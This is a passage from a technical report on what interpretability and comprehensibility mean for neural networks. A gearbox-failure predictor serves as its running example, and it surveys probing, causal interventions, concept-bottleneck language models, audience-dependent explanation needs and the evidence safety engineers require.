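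These scores are easy to misread because guessing would be right half the time. A network left with no useful information would still have an accuracy of about 50%, so necessity would normally be at most 1 − 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.44. The score of 0.40 is close to that maximum. A sufficiency of 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 would be no better than guessing. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those for random components of the same size.

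The four concepts seem to contain most of the information the network needs, but combining them does not restore its full accuracy, which is typical. Barez and colleagues estimate that the parts researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour usually explain 60–80% of its variation. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so when a developer removes one, another can still produce that output.

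### The right answers by the wrong steps

Rabold and colleagues went beyond single concepts and tried to state a network's whole reasoning as rules. They made collages of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in their normal places or mixed up, and adapted three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) to tell the two kinds apart. They used concept vectors to locate the facial features in each picture. A program that learns logical rules then derived a description of each network from 100 of these pictures. The rule for VGG16 was that a face contains a nose above a mouth, with another feature above the nose.

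On 1,998 test images, the rules gave the same answer as the networks between 99.05% and 99.75% of the time. Rabold and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful. But every network was right more than 99% of the time, so a correct definition of a face, written by someone who had never seen the networks, would have agreed with them about as often. The agreement is evidence that the rules describe the task, but much weaker evidence that the networks compare the positions of noses and mouths. Rabold and colleagues also say they did not check whether their three concepts covered what the networks used.

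An explanation must predict a network's activations to match its steps as well as its outputs. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, such a match is always relative to a distribution of data, so an explanation that matches the network on data from ordinary gearboxes may not match it on data from gearboxes with a new lubricant. The paper also requires enough detail to reconstruct what each explained component computes, so a description like "a mathematical function" is too coarse.

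Suppose the explanation is that the network detects a vibration pattern, infers wear from it and predicts failure from the wear. Barez and colleagues describe two experiments that test steps like these.

- In an interchange intervention, the developer copies the activations that supposedly represent wear from gearbox 14 into a run on a healthy gearbox. If the explanation is right, the network should now predict failure.
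- In causal scrubbing, the developer replaces activations with ones from a case that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as a gearbox with the same wear but from another factory. The prediction should stay the same.

Passing such a test is still not proof. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but acted through a parallel pathway that was normally dormant. Madsen and colleagues raise the related concern that if a change puts a model into a state that did not occur in training, its response shows how it extrapolates. Copying in activations recorded on data from a real gearbox is safer in this respect than setting activations to zero, but the resulting combination may still be one that no real gearbox would produce.

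### Hands, arms and distant pedestrians

A network could represent every concept and use them all, but connect them in ways that make no sense. One check compares the directions of concept vectors using cosine similarity:

similarity = ⟨a, b⟩ / (length of a × length of b).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. In a gearbox network, one might expect the vector for "worn bearing" to be closer to the one for "hot oil" than to the one for "new paint".

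Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, applied this check to body parts (leg, arm, foot, hand and eye), which matter for detecting pedestrians. She examined two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and an object detector, Mask R-CNN. The images came from MS COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have marked the joints of human figures. Schwalbe drew lines between the marked points to label legs and arms, and used single points for the other parts.

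She first had to improve the method, because Net2Vec's average scores for parts of objects were below 0.05, which a probe could reach by marking the entire image as a hand. The probes did much better with a different training procedure, although hands and feet remained difficult in the two smaller networks.

None of the similarities was negative, so no body part counted as evidence against another. Eyes differed most from the rest, while hands were close to arms and feet to legs. This is expected from anatomy, but the labels may be partly responsible. Schwalbe approximated a hand by the wrist joint, which is also where an arm ends, so the two probes probably learned from overlapping areas of the image.

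Schwalbe also checked whether the networks represent a body part in the same way at different distances. A pedestrian detector that recognised legs only in close-ups would be dangerous. She estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between joints and sorted the people into "far", "middle" and "close". Each category had more than 10,000 training examples of every body part. She trained probes on one size at a time and compared them with probes trained on all sizes.

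The probes trained on all sizes showed no bias towards any size beyond what the scoring method would cause. Training on a single size sometimes worsened results even for that size, which suggests that the sizes share at least part of their representation. In the layers where the probes worked best, the single-size vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the vector for all sizes (an angle of less than about 46 degrees). The vectors for distant figures deviated most. Schwalbe concluded that the representations are mostly independent of size.

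The qualifier "mostly" is fair because no combination of the single-size vectors fully reproduced the vector for all sizes. The experiment also did not remove the body parts to see whether the detector used them.

A comparable check for the gearbox network would vary the shaft speed, which changes how often a pitted ring causes jolts. The developer could train a wear probe at each speed and compare the vectors. Low similarity would suggest that the network has learned separate patterns for different speeds, so it might miss wear at a speed missing from the records. Engineers can also turn such expectations into logical safety rules.

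### Who chooses the concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. If mechanics label only wear, heat and load, probing won't reveal that the network also responds to water in the oil. Methods like ACE avoid this limit by grouping the activations first, but someone must then decide what each group means. A developer might name a group "high-frequency noise" where a mechanic would recognise a dry bearing. Barez and colleagues warn that explanations that interpretability researchers understand may be opaque to domain experts, and vice versa.

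Rabold and colleagues suggest starting with a large set of concepts from the domain and letting the rule-learning program discard the irrelevant ones. This is a reasonable compromise for gearboxes, where a maintenance manual already lists most of the relevant parts and faults. But it requires a lot of labelling, and the list will still reflect what the manual's writers considered important.

People and models can also use different levels of detail. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) notes that a doctor may be sure that high blood pressure matters for heart disease but unsure where "high" begins. It describes a project in which a radiologist wrote rules using words such as "large", while a program learned numerical thresholds from data. The radiologist then compared the two sets and could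 reject learned rules that conflicted with medical knowledge.

Even experts can mislabel a feature if two concepts always occur together in the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. One unit becomes active whenever the model chooses the Spanish masculine article "el". The unit could represent "doctor" or "male", because every training example fits both labels. If it represents "doctor", the model infers a person's sex from their job, whereas if it represents "male", the model may only be repeating what the sentence states. Testing the model on sentences about a male nurse or a female doctor could show which label is correct.

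The wear probe has the same weakness if most of the worn bearings came from one factory. Its 93% score might then mostly measure how well it identifies the factory. Testing the probe separately on each factory's bearings would show whether it had learned anything about wear.

### Useful features without a name

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature whose removal changes 22 of 100 warnings. The network's predictions are less accurate without the feature, but it matches none of the concepts on the mechanics' list. By the domain criterion, this step is not interpretable for now. We cannot tell from the network's activations whether the feature reflects an error or a real pattern that the mechanics have not yet identified.

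The mechanics could open the gearboxes in which the feature is strongest. If they find hairline cracks in the housing that nobody had thought to check for, the feature was an unrecognised sign of damage that they can now name. If they instead find that one contractor loosely fitted all the sensors on those machines, the feature was an artefact. Before the inspection, every accuracy test could give the same result in both cases.

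Kovalerchuk and colleagues allow for discovery by separating two stages. They call a model "explainable" if it uses only terms from the domain, and "explained" if an expert also accepts it based on domain knowledge. Scientists often reach the first stage before the second. They give the example of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which preceded a physical theory of why they hold.

The comparison with Kepler's laws is more useful for surprising rules than for nameless features. Kepler's laws related quantities that astronomers already knew, such as distance and time, so others could check them immediately. A mechanic can likewise test an unexpected relation between oil temperature and wear. To test a nameless feature, someone first has to find out what to measure.

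Kovalerchuk and colleagues take a stricter view of calculations that combine unlike quantities. They consider a weighted sum of blood pressure and temperature meaningless in medicine, so in their view a model that relies on such sums gives only a "quasi-explanation". Applied consistently, this standard would rule out most units in a neural network, which compute weighted sums of whatever they receive. It also seems too strict for medicine. Doctors use risk scores that add points for age to points for past illnesses, and they treat the total as meaningful. A sum can become meaningful in a domain once specialists find it useful and agree on what it indicates.

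### A language model built around concepts

Developers can require a model to use concepts from the start instead of searching for them after training. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Earlier concept bottleneck models mostly handled narrow tasks with a short list of concepts. A general language model needs a much longer list, so the team built a system called Atlas, which extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and condensed them into more than 33,000 concepts. Atlas then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

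Steerling-8B has a concept module just before its output. For each possible next token, the model's score is a sum of contributions:

score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + residual.

If "sport" contributes 2.1 to the score for the word "goal", "politics" contributes −0.3, and other concepts and the residual add 1.1, the score is 2.9. Removing "sport" at this stage lowers it to 0.8. We can predict this change exactly because the model calculates the score by adding these numbers. A probe doesn't guarantee an exact prediction, because the network's designers never required its output to depend on the probe's direction.

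Madsen and colleagues separate this causal guarantee from whether the concepts are named correctly. Their "causal faithfulness" requires that the explanation refer to variables the model computes with, that it predict the effects of changing them, and that the model be trained to handle such changes. "Semantic faithfulness" requires that people describe the variables accurately and that the named variables account for enough of the prediction. A variable labelled "sport" could pass every causal test and still have an incomplete label because it also carries information about gender, a problem the researchers call concept leakage.

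The model also has room for unknown concepts, because no fixed list covers everything in a text. Madsen and colleagues report that models trained with more computing power identified the labelled concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through concepts instead of the residual. They also report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, the loss in performance from the added structure did not grow with scale. These are the developers' own measurements, and other groups would have to repeat them before anyone could treat the small loss as a general result.

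The design makes only the final step visible. The layers that calculate how much "sport" is present are still an ordinary neural network, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The list of concepts also comes from general text rather than a specialist vocabulary, so a hospital or a maintenance company would have to check whether it includes the concepts that matter in its work and whether the model uses them as specialists do.

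### Claims that can fail a test

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, like other scientific claims. Many current claims fall short because changing a feature also affects unrelated behaviour or affects similar inputs differently, or because several features seem to control the same behaviour. One study they cite found a feature linked to a language model's refusals in chats, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

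Comparing results with a baseline is just as important. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests. A high score on those tests is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's real components.

No experiment could refute the claim that "the network understands bearing wear." The gearbox developer could instead make a prediction about next month's data from a factory not used to fit the probes. The prediction could be that removing all linearly readable information about wear will change at least 30 of 100 warnings, while removing the same number of random directions will change fewer than 5. Another engineer could repeat the test with newly fitted probes and get a different answer.

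Choosing 30 would still be a judgement. Barez and colleagues propose reporting how well importance scores match the effects of interventions, how complete and stable the findings are, and whether the identified parts cause the behaviour. They also propose testing whether people can use the explanation to predict the model. They concede that the thresholds for these measures may lack a theoretical basis. A company running car wash pumps might accept a network in which a fifth of each prediction comes from unnamed features, while a passenger ferry operator might not.

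## How the audience changes both criteria

The car wash company and the ferry operator could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it is good enough. Differences between people affect the two criteria differently, and explaining how requires a way to describe an audience. Researchers have described audiences by people's roles, by questions about their situation, and by what they know and want.

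### Six roles and four communities

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by their relation to a machine learning system. In the gearbox company, their six roles might look like this:

- Creators build or own the system. The developer and the company itself are creators.
- Operators enter data and receive the output, like a technician in the control room.
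- Executors make decisions based on the output, like the maintenance analyst.
- Decision-subjects live with the consequences, like the crew whose production line stops.
- Data-subjects are people whose personal data went into training. The company has some if its records name the technician who did each repair.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system, like the safety engineer.

One person can have several roles, and it isn't always clear who has which. In a medical example, Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor was, because the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient decides whether to have it.

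The roles help predict what people need. An executor who never operates the system gains little from transparency, while data-subjects can benefit only from transparency because they see no outputs. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may fear that applicants will use this knowledge to game the model. Similarly, a production manager who earns a bonus for avoiding stoppages might learn that vibration triggers most alarms and move the sensor to a spot that vibrates less.

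Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, classify audiences by motive. Developers want to test and improve their applications, theorists want to understand how neural networks work, ethicists want fairness and accountability, and users want to know whether to act on an output. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists care more about verification (whether the system is built correctly), so they tend to look inside it. Users and ethicists care more about validation (whether it is the right system), for which post-hoc explanations are often useful.

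They admit that this may overgeneralise, and the gearbox case suggests it does. A maintenance analyst who suspects that the network recognises factories instead of wear is a user, but still needs to know about the network's inner workings. The category of users is also very wide. In an insurance example, it includes the employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the clients, who could hardly all use the same interface.

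### Who, why and where

Three of the five questions about comprehensibility in Gleicher's *Towards Comprehensible Modeling* describe an audience's situation. For these three, Gleicher lists five groups of people, six reasons for wanting to understand a model, and ten stages of the modelling process. The reasons include improving performance, building theory and convincing others, and the stages run from identifying a problem to disseminating the results. The lists give 300 combinations, and Gleicher concludes that no single approach is likely to be best for all of them.

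The answers to these questions can change for the same person. While the company is cleaning its data, the analyst may need to know how the network handles missing readings. After an alarm, the same analyst needs to know which part is faulty.

The reason for wanting an explanation can also change what counts as a problem. Gleicher describes a classifier that uses measurements of language to score how comic Shakespeare's plays are. He asks whether its results reflect a mistake in the model or reveal something about the plays. Someone who wants better performance would look for the mistake, while someone building a theory of comedy might start with the plays.

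### What a job title leaves out

The gearbox company might employ two maintenance analysts, one who repaired gearboxes for 20 years before moving to a desk and one who joined six months ago with a degree in statistics. Tomsett and colleagues would class both as executors, and Preece and colleagues would class both as users. Gleicher's questions might not separate them either, if they receive the same alarm and want it explained for the same reason.

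*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes what people know separately from what they need. Their knowledge can be formal (learned as theory), instrumental (the skill of applying theory with tools) or personal (gained from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the "milieu" (the surrounding workplace and society).

| Context | The former mechanic | The statistics graduate |
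|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Has never read a chart of feature contributions | Knows the theory and has used SHAP |
| Gearboxes | Can hear a worn bearing and remembers repairs that failed | Knows what a bearing is from a textbook |
| The plant | Knows that technicians fit extra sensors to machines they distrust | Knows only the official maintenance procedure |

A contribution chart would probably suit the graduate better than the mechanic. But the mechanic could explain why an extra sensor predicts failure, which the developer would otherwise struggle to recognise as a flaw. Suresh and colleagues argue that people with little knowledge of machine learning may have the personal knowledge needed to find or fix an error, whereas most classifications treat debugging as a developer's need.

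They also describe needs at three levels: long-term goals (understanding a model and trusting it), shorter-term objectives such as justifying an action or contesting a decision, and immediate tasks such as judging whether a prediction is reliable. The same task can serve different objectives. An analyst might check the alarm for gearbox 14 to decide on a repair, or to answer a production manager who complains about the stoppage.

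Suresh and colleagues applied their scheme to 58 papers on explanation systems or their users. They found people with formal knowledge of machine learning in 15 papers, people with instrumental knowledge in 23, and people with personal knowledge, such as a researcher's intuition, in only two.

Such a detailed scheme is hard to put into practice, because a company can't design a separate screen for every combination of knowledge and need unless software tailors the text automatically. Roles are still a sensible way to decide whom to consult, but the company should then find out what those people know and what they are trying to do.

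### Why comprehensibility needs an audience

Suppose the company gives both analysts the same contribution chart and the same 20 questions about the network's predictions. The mechanic answers 11 correctly and the graduate answers 18. Since the network and the chart were the same, the difference in scores comes from the readers.

The chart has no score independent of its readers. The average of 14.5 describes how well these two people did, and a different pair would have a different average. Muggleton and colleagues' measure is also an average over a population, so it is undefined without one. The audience is therefore part of the definition of comprehensibility, not a source of error in measuring it.

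Comprehensibility depends on the audience, but once the company has named the audience, the presentation and the task, a test can show that its claim is wrong. The company can also improve comprehensibility by training the audience. If the mechanic takes a two-day course and then answers 16 questions correctly, comprehensibility has risen even though the network's weights have not changed.

### What stays fixed once the terms are chosen

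The course would not improve the network's interpretability, which depends on the vocabulary and level of detail being used. A mechanic reasons about worn rings, while a lubricant chemist reasons about oxidised oil. If the network has a step that tracks worn rings but none that tracks oxidation, it could be interpretable in the mechanic's terms but not in the chemist's.

This is a difference between two vocabularies rather than two audiences, since a chemist who asked whether the network tracked worn rings would get the same answer as the mechanic.

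Suppose the company agrees on a list of concepts, a level of detail, and a definition of "worn" as any pit deeper than half a millimetre, and that removing all linearly readable information about wear changes 60 of 100 warnings. The result is the same for the developer, who understands the experiment, and the chief executive, who doesn't. If someone made a mistake in running the experiment, others could find it by repeating the work.

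Specialists do not always agree on their terms. If one mechanic calls a ring worn at the first pit and another only when it becomes noisy, the developer should test both definitions and report both results. Terms also change over time. When mechanics learn to recognise hairline cracks in the housing, a feature that tracks those cracks but had no name becomes interpretable, although the network is unchanged. Whether a feature is interpretable therefore depends on the terms used, but anyone who uses the same terms should get the same answer.

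Tomsett and colleagues would reject the wording of this conclusion, because they define interpretability as the degree to which someone gains and can use information from a system's explanations and transparency. By that definition, the mechanic's course made the network more interpretable. The property they define is close to comprehensibility, and "to whom is it interpretable?" is the right question to ask about it. The corresponding question about the domain criterion is "in which terms?".

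Zhou and Danks (2020) raise a more serious challenge in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*. They argue that people with different interests and goals require different types of intelligibility. If goals determine what counts as intelligible, it may seem that no result can be independent of the audience.

Goals affect judgements of interpretability in two ways. They guide the choice of vocabulary and level, since a company that wants to save energy may care more about friction than about cracks. They also affect how close a match must be, which is why the ferry operator might reject a network that the car wash company accepts. But if the two companies test the same network in the same terms, their goals don't affect how many warnings change. Zhou and Danks's argument is compatible with this, but it does imply that a claim of interpretability should state both the terms and the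 threshold, because both depend on somebody's goals.

A result that doesn't depend on the audience can still be of no use to it. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop of 33 specialists in technology, design, law and policy. One policymaker there called the technical community's definition of explainable machine learning "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's insides without a clear objective. The complaint would be fair if the gearbox developer spent months testing for oxidised oil when nobody at the plant needed to know about it.

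### The doctor's two conversations

Doran et al. draw a comparison with a doctor who speaks differently to patients and to colleagues. They conclude from it that the user's background and purpose determine whether a comprehensible or an interpretable system, as they define the terms, is better.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses heart failure from breathlessness, swollen ankles and a scan. She tells the patient that his heart is pumping too weakly and fluid is collecting in his legs, but she tells a cardiologist what fraction of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Both may understand her well, and the diagnosis rests on medical reasoning in both conversations.

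Now suppose she guessed. Her last three patients had heart failure, so she assumed this one did too, and then picked the findings that fitted. She could give the patient and the cardiologist the same explanations as before, and both would understand them just as well. But the process that led to the diagnosis no longer makes medical sense.

Under the definitions used here, the two conversations show how comprehensibility varies between audiences, while interpretability concerns the reasoning that preceded them. The cardiologist hears more detail and is more likely to notice a flaw, but cannot check a step that the doctor leaves out.

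The analogy also understates how hard it is to explain a machine's reasoning. Doctors learn the same vocabulary in training, so they can usually explain their reasoning in terms a colleague recognises, but a network's steps may have no counterpart in medicine. According to Preece and colleagues, engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules based on specialists' knowledge. These systems could print a record of their reasoning. The records were often too complex for developers, and they meant little to users because specialists did not recognise the way the systems reasoned. Some engineers responded by rebuilding the knowledge inside the systems to make the reasoning more recognisable. Simpler wording might have made the records less complex, but specialists would still not have recognised the reasoning.

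### Developers who misread their own tools

Developers know more about machine learning than most people who see an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used SHAP and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that a person can read each feature's effect from its curve. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in their work, observed 11 as they used the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197.

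According to the summary in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), data scientists often misused the two tools and trusted the results too much. One of the tools was a readable model, so the problem does not seem limited to post-hoc explanations.

This could happen with gearboxes. Suppose the company's software replaces missing oil temperatures with the fleet average, 62 °C. Temperature sensors often stop working on machines that are about to fail, so the network learns to associate a reading of exactly 62 °C with failure. A chart of predicted risk against oil temperature then shows a spike at 62 °C. A developer who knows how the software fills gaps would suspect the data, but one who doesn't may trust the chart and look for an explanation in the chemistry of the lubricant. That developer needs to know how the company prepared its records, which more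 training in neural networks would not teach.

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They use "interpretability" to mean a match between how a person expects a system to behave and how it does behave, which is closer to what this report calls comprehensibility. They distinguish people who build models, people who look for faults in them, and people who use their results.

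In these companies, people in different roles often worked together to understand a model. They compared their ideas of how it worked while planning, building and deploying it, and these discussions helped them trust one another as well as the model. For the gearbox network, mechanics could write down before training which readings should matter, and later discuss with the developer where the model differs from their list. But the study is better evidence about developers than about the people who use their models, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the researchers recruited through acquaintances and referrals.

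*Gamut*, another study of professional data scientists, found that they adapted explanations to particular audiences and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. To do this well, a developer has to judge correctly what the audience knows. *Are Metrics Enough?* (Suh, Appleby and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hong and colleagues' interviewees found that difficult.

### Analysts who stop asking questions

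Suh and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six subject matter experts in areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance at a large pharmaceutical company. Both groups wanted to know about a model's strengths, weaknesses and unusual cases. But the experts felt overwhelmed by data science presentations, discouraged from asking for clarification, and unsure whether the models met their needs.

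Common charts could add to the confusion, so data scientists used summary figures such as the mean squared error instead. Suppose a model estimates how many days a gearbox has left, with a mean squared error of 64. The square root is 8, so a typical error is about eight days. An analyst cannot tell from this figure whether the model usually estimates too few days or too many. This matters because an estimate eight days too short leads to an early repair, while one eight days too long may let the gearbox fail.

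The researchers then prepared a presentation with four visualisations. Subject matter experts who saw it reported feeling more comfortable discussing the model and better able to judge its risks. To show that the presentation improved their decisions, researchers would need to study the decisions they made afterwards.

Analysts also need to know when to overrule a model. At Bhatt and colleagues' workshop, a participant from healthcare said that clinicians must understand how a diagnostic model works and when it fails before they feel comfortable overruling it. Clinicians may have no time to learn this, so the participant imagined a new profession of people trained in both medicine and machine learning who would explain the model's behaviour to them.

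An explanation that helps a developer may not suit an analyst. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked experts in explainable AI how important various criteria were for different uses. They also surveyed crowd workers acting as an application's users. The criteria included faithfulness, compactness (giving only necessary information), actionability (helping the reader decide what to do next) and coherence with what the reader already knows.

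The criteria can conflict. Liao and colleagues expect an engineer debugging a model to insist on faithfulness, while a layperson making a decision may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. They also report that experts and end users saw the criteria differently. Both surveys collected opinions, so they do not show which explanations lead to better decisions. An analyst who prefers a shorter explanation may not know what it leaves out. If it omits the extra sensor, the analyst could order an unnecessary gearbox repair.

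Coherence is an especially clear example of a judgement that depends on the audience. The mechanic and the graduate know different things, so the same explanation can agree with what one of them knows and surprise the other.

Liao and colleagues also question the common practice of testing an explanation by whether people can predict the model's output. They cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this ability was a poor guide to people's success in real tasks. For people who make decisions with a model's help, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether an explanation lets them recognise an uncertain prediction.

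### The same wishes, served unequally

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, compared groups directly, though they studied generative AI instead of predictive models. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. They define "transparency" broadly, to include source citations, privacy information and independent audits as well as access to a model's parts.

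Participants rated the importance of 13 features from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The gap for a feature is its mean rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, minus the percentage of participants who said it was available. A mean rating of 4 becomes 75, so if 40% say the feature is available, the gap is 35 points.

All three groups wanted above all to trust that outputs were accurate and to protect their privacy. But the average gap was about 35 points for end-users and less than 20 for builders. Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The gap was especially large for indications of a system's confidence, at 55 points for end-users and 29 for builders.

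Smith and colleagues see the pattern as a sign of power, because builders have more influence over which features exist. It may also reflect differences in knowledge, since only 29% of end-users knew of system cards (documents in which developers describe a system and its risks), compared with 73% of builders. The survey counts a feature as unavailable if people cannot find it, even if it exists. Each gap is an average rating minus a percentage of people, so its size means little by itself, and comparing gaps between groups is more informative.

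The survey also supports Suresh and colleagues' view that a person's role alone does not determine what they need, since end-users' answers varied with the task and the stakes. When the question was low-stakes, 12% of end-users put a statement of the system's limits among the three features they would find most useful, compared with 44% when the question was about health.

### What developers and analysts need

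The table applies this evidence to the gearbox company. Each row combines a job with a task because a job title such as "developer" or "analyst" is not enough to determine the entries. The company would still have to adjust the entries to what each person knows.

| Audience and task | Question | Useful presentation | Right level of detail | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer looking for a flaw | Does the network rely on anything other than the gearbox's condition? | All feature contributions, results of interventions, and notes on how the company collected the data and filled gaps | Single features and internal units, linked to named concepts where possible | Developers find more of the faults that a colleague has planted in test copies, without reporting more false ones |
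| Developer handing the network to analysts | When will the network mislead them? | Annotated examples of correct and incorrect warnings | Gearbox types, operating conditions and numbers of errors | Analysts can identify new cases in which they should not rely on the network |
| Analyst with one alarm | Which part should the crew inspect, and how certain is the warning? | A short message with the part, the main reason and the network's confidence | Parts and symptoms | Crews find a fault in the named part more often than without the message |
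| Analyst with two alarms and one crew | Which gearbox can wait? | A side-by-side comparison of the estimated days left, with the likely error | Days, risks and the cost of stopping each machine | Fewer breakdowns among the gearboxes left running, with no increase in needless stoppages |

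## What safety experts need from each criterion

The safety engineer has to convince others that the gearbox network is safe to use. In industries such as aviation, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The argument breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support or refute each one.

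How strong a safety case a network needs depends on how people use its predictions. Suppose mechanics open every gearbox once a month, whatever the network predicts. A missed warning then matters little, because the next inspection will probably reveal the fault. If the company stops the monthly inspections and opens a gearbox only after a warning, a missed warning could let a gearbox break up beside a worker. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a similar view of AI tools in aviation. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs, but it does if people rely on unverified outputs in safety-related work.

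McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, explain why machine learning makes safety arguments harder to write. With conventional safety-critical software, engineers set out requirements, refine them at every stage of design, and verify that the program meets them. With a neural network, developers train the model, measure its performance and adjust it until it performs well enough. No requirement corresponds to an individual weight, so the safety case needs other kinds of evidence.

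### Approval, supervision and investigation

Safety experts need explanations to do different things at different times. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* is guidance for a University of York programme on autonomous systems. Ward notes that one project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and needs to predict the system's behaviour. Ward uses "interpretability" for almost any way of understanding a system, so the guidance covers both criteria. How much each criterion matters depends on whether experts are approving a design, supervising its operation or investigating an accident.

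An expert who approves a design relies mainly on interpretability, because they have to judge how the design will behave in cases nobody has seen. If the network uses a step that tracks worn rings, the expert has some reason to expect correct warnings about a new gearbox with the same bearings. If the step tracks the factory instead, the expert has reason to expect errors. The expert also needs evidence that analysts will understand the warnings, but a test with analysts can provide this, so the expert doesn't have to find the warnings easy to read.

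In an example from intensive care, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. On 231 other admissions, one network was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, which gave a hospital little reason to prefer either. The researchers then used DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that compares a network's activations with those for a neutral reference input and assigns the difference to the input features. The network with the slightly higher score relied noticeably on age and gender. The other hardly used them and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of a patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode.

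The comparison would help an approver, but it is only partial evidence of interpretability because DeepLIFT showed which inputs mattered, not what the networks computed from them. McDermid and colleagues also warn against concluding that the second network is less biased, because removing a characteristic such as gender from a model's calculations rarely removes the risk of bias.

People supervising a system in operation mainly need comprehensibility. A technician may have five minutes to decide whether to stop a gearbox, and a correct account of the network's internal units would not help. McDermid and colleagues pair this task with explanations of single predictions, given at the same time as the prediction. They doubt that even these would be useful to the driver of a highly automated car. Developers might therefore be justified in choosing a powerful model that nobody can understand while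 the car is driving, provided investigators can analyse it after an incident.

An accident investigator needs both criteria. Suppose gearbox 14 breaks up two days after an analyst postponed its repair. The investigator has to find out why the network gave the estimate it did, and whether the same fault affects other gearboxes. If the company saved the sensor readings and that version of the network, the investigator can run it again, recompute every activation and test whether a working temperature sensor would have changed the result. This is impossible if the developer has since retrained the network and kept no copy. The investigator also has to ask whether the warning on the screen was comprehensible to the analyst, which doesn't depend on how well the investigator understands the network.

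Neither criterion covers the human decisions behind a model. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods can show which features influenced a prediction, but people have to justify relying on those features. An investigator who learns that the network did not use oil temperature still has to find out who left it out of the training data, and why.

### Searching for broken rules

Interpretability can provide evidence for a safety case if engineers write down a rule that should hold and then look for violations. For a pedestrian detector, one rule is that a visible head implies a person. An ordinary test cannot check this rule inside the detector, because the detector outputs people but not heads.

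In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used concept probes to read domain concepts from a network's activations. They attached probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, without changing either. If a probe finds an arm where the detector reports no one, the detector may have missed a person, such as one mostly hidden behind a parked car.

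Probes and detectors output degrees of confidence, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In one version, the truth value of "if a, then b" is

1 − a + ab.

If the arm probe gives 0.9 at some point in an image and the detector's confidence in a person there is 0.2, the truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. Subtracting it from 1 gives an alarm score of 0.72. If the detector's confidence were 0.95, the alarm score would be only 0.045. The score for a whole image is the highest average of these alarm scores over small square windows.

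The monitor's scores were better than guessing but far from reliable. Given one image in which the detector missed a large part of a person and one in which it did not, the monitor scored the first higher about 70% of the time for EfficientDet D1 and 63% for Mask R-CNN. Guessing would achieve 50%. With a strict threshold for EfficientDet D1, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. With a loose threshold, it caught 98% of them, and about 60% of its alarms were correct. Whether the loose threshold helps depends on how often the detector fails. If 60% of the images were faulty, raising an alarm on every image would do slightly better.

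The images with the worst violations were more informative than the scores. In these images, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people, and it seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. A safety engineer can learn from findings like these when the detector fails, and a developer can add suitable images to the training data.

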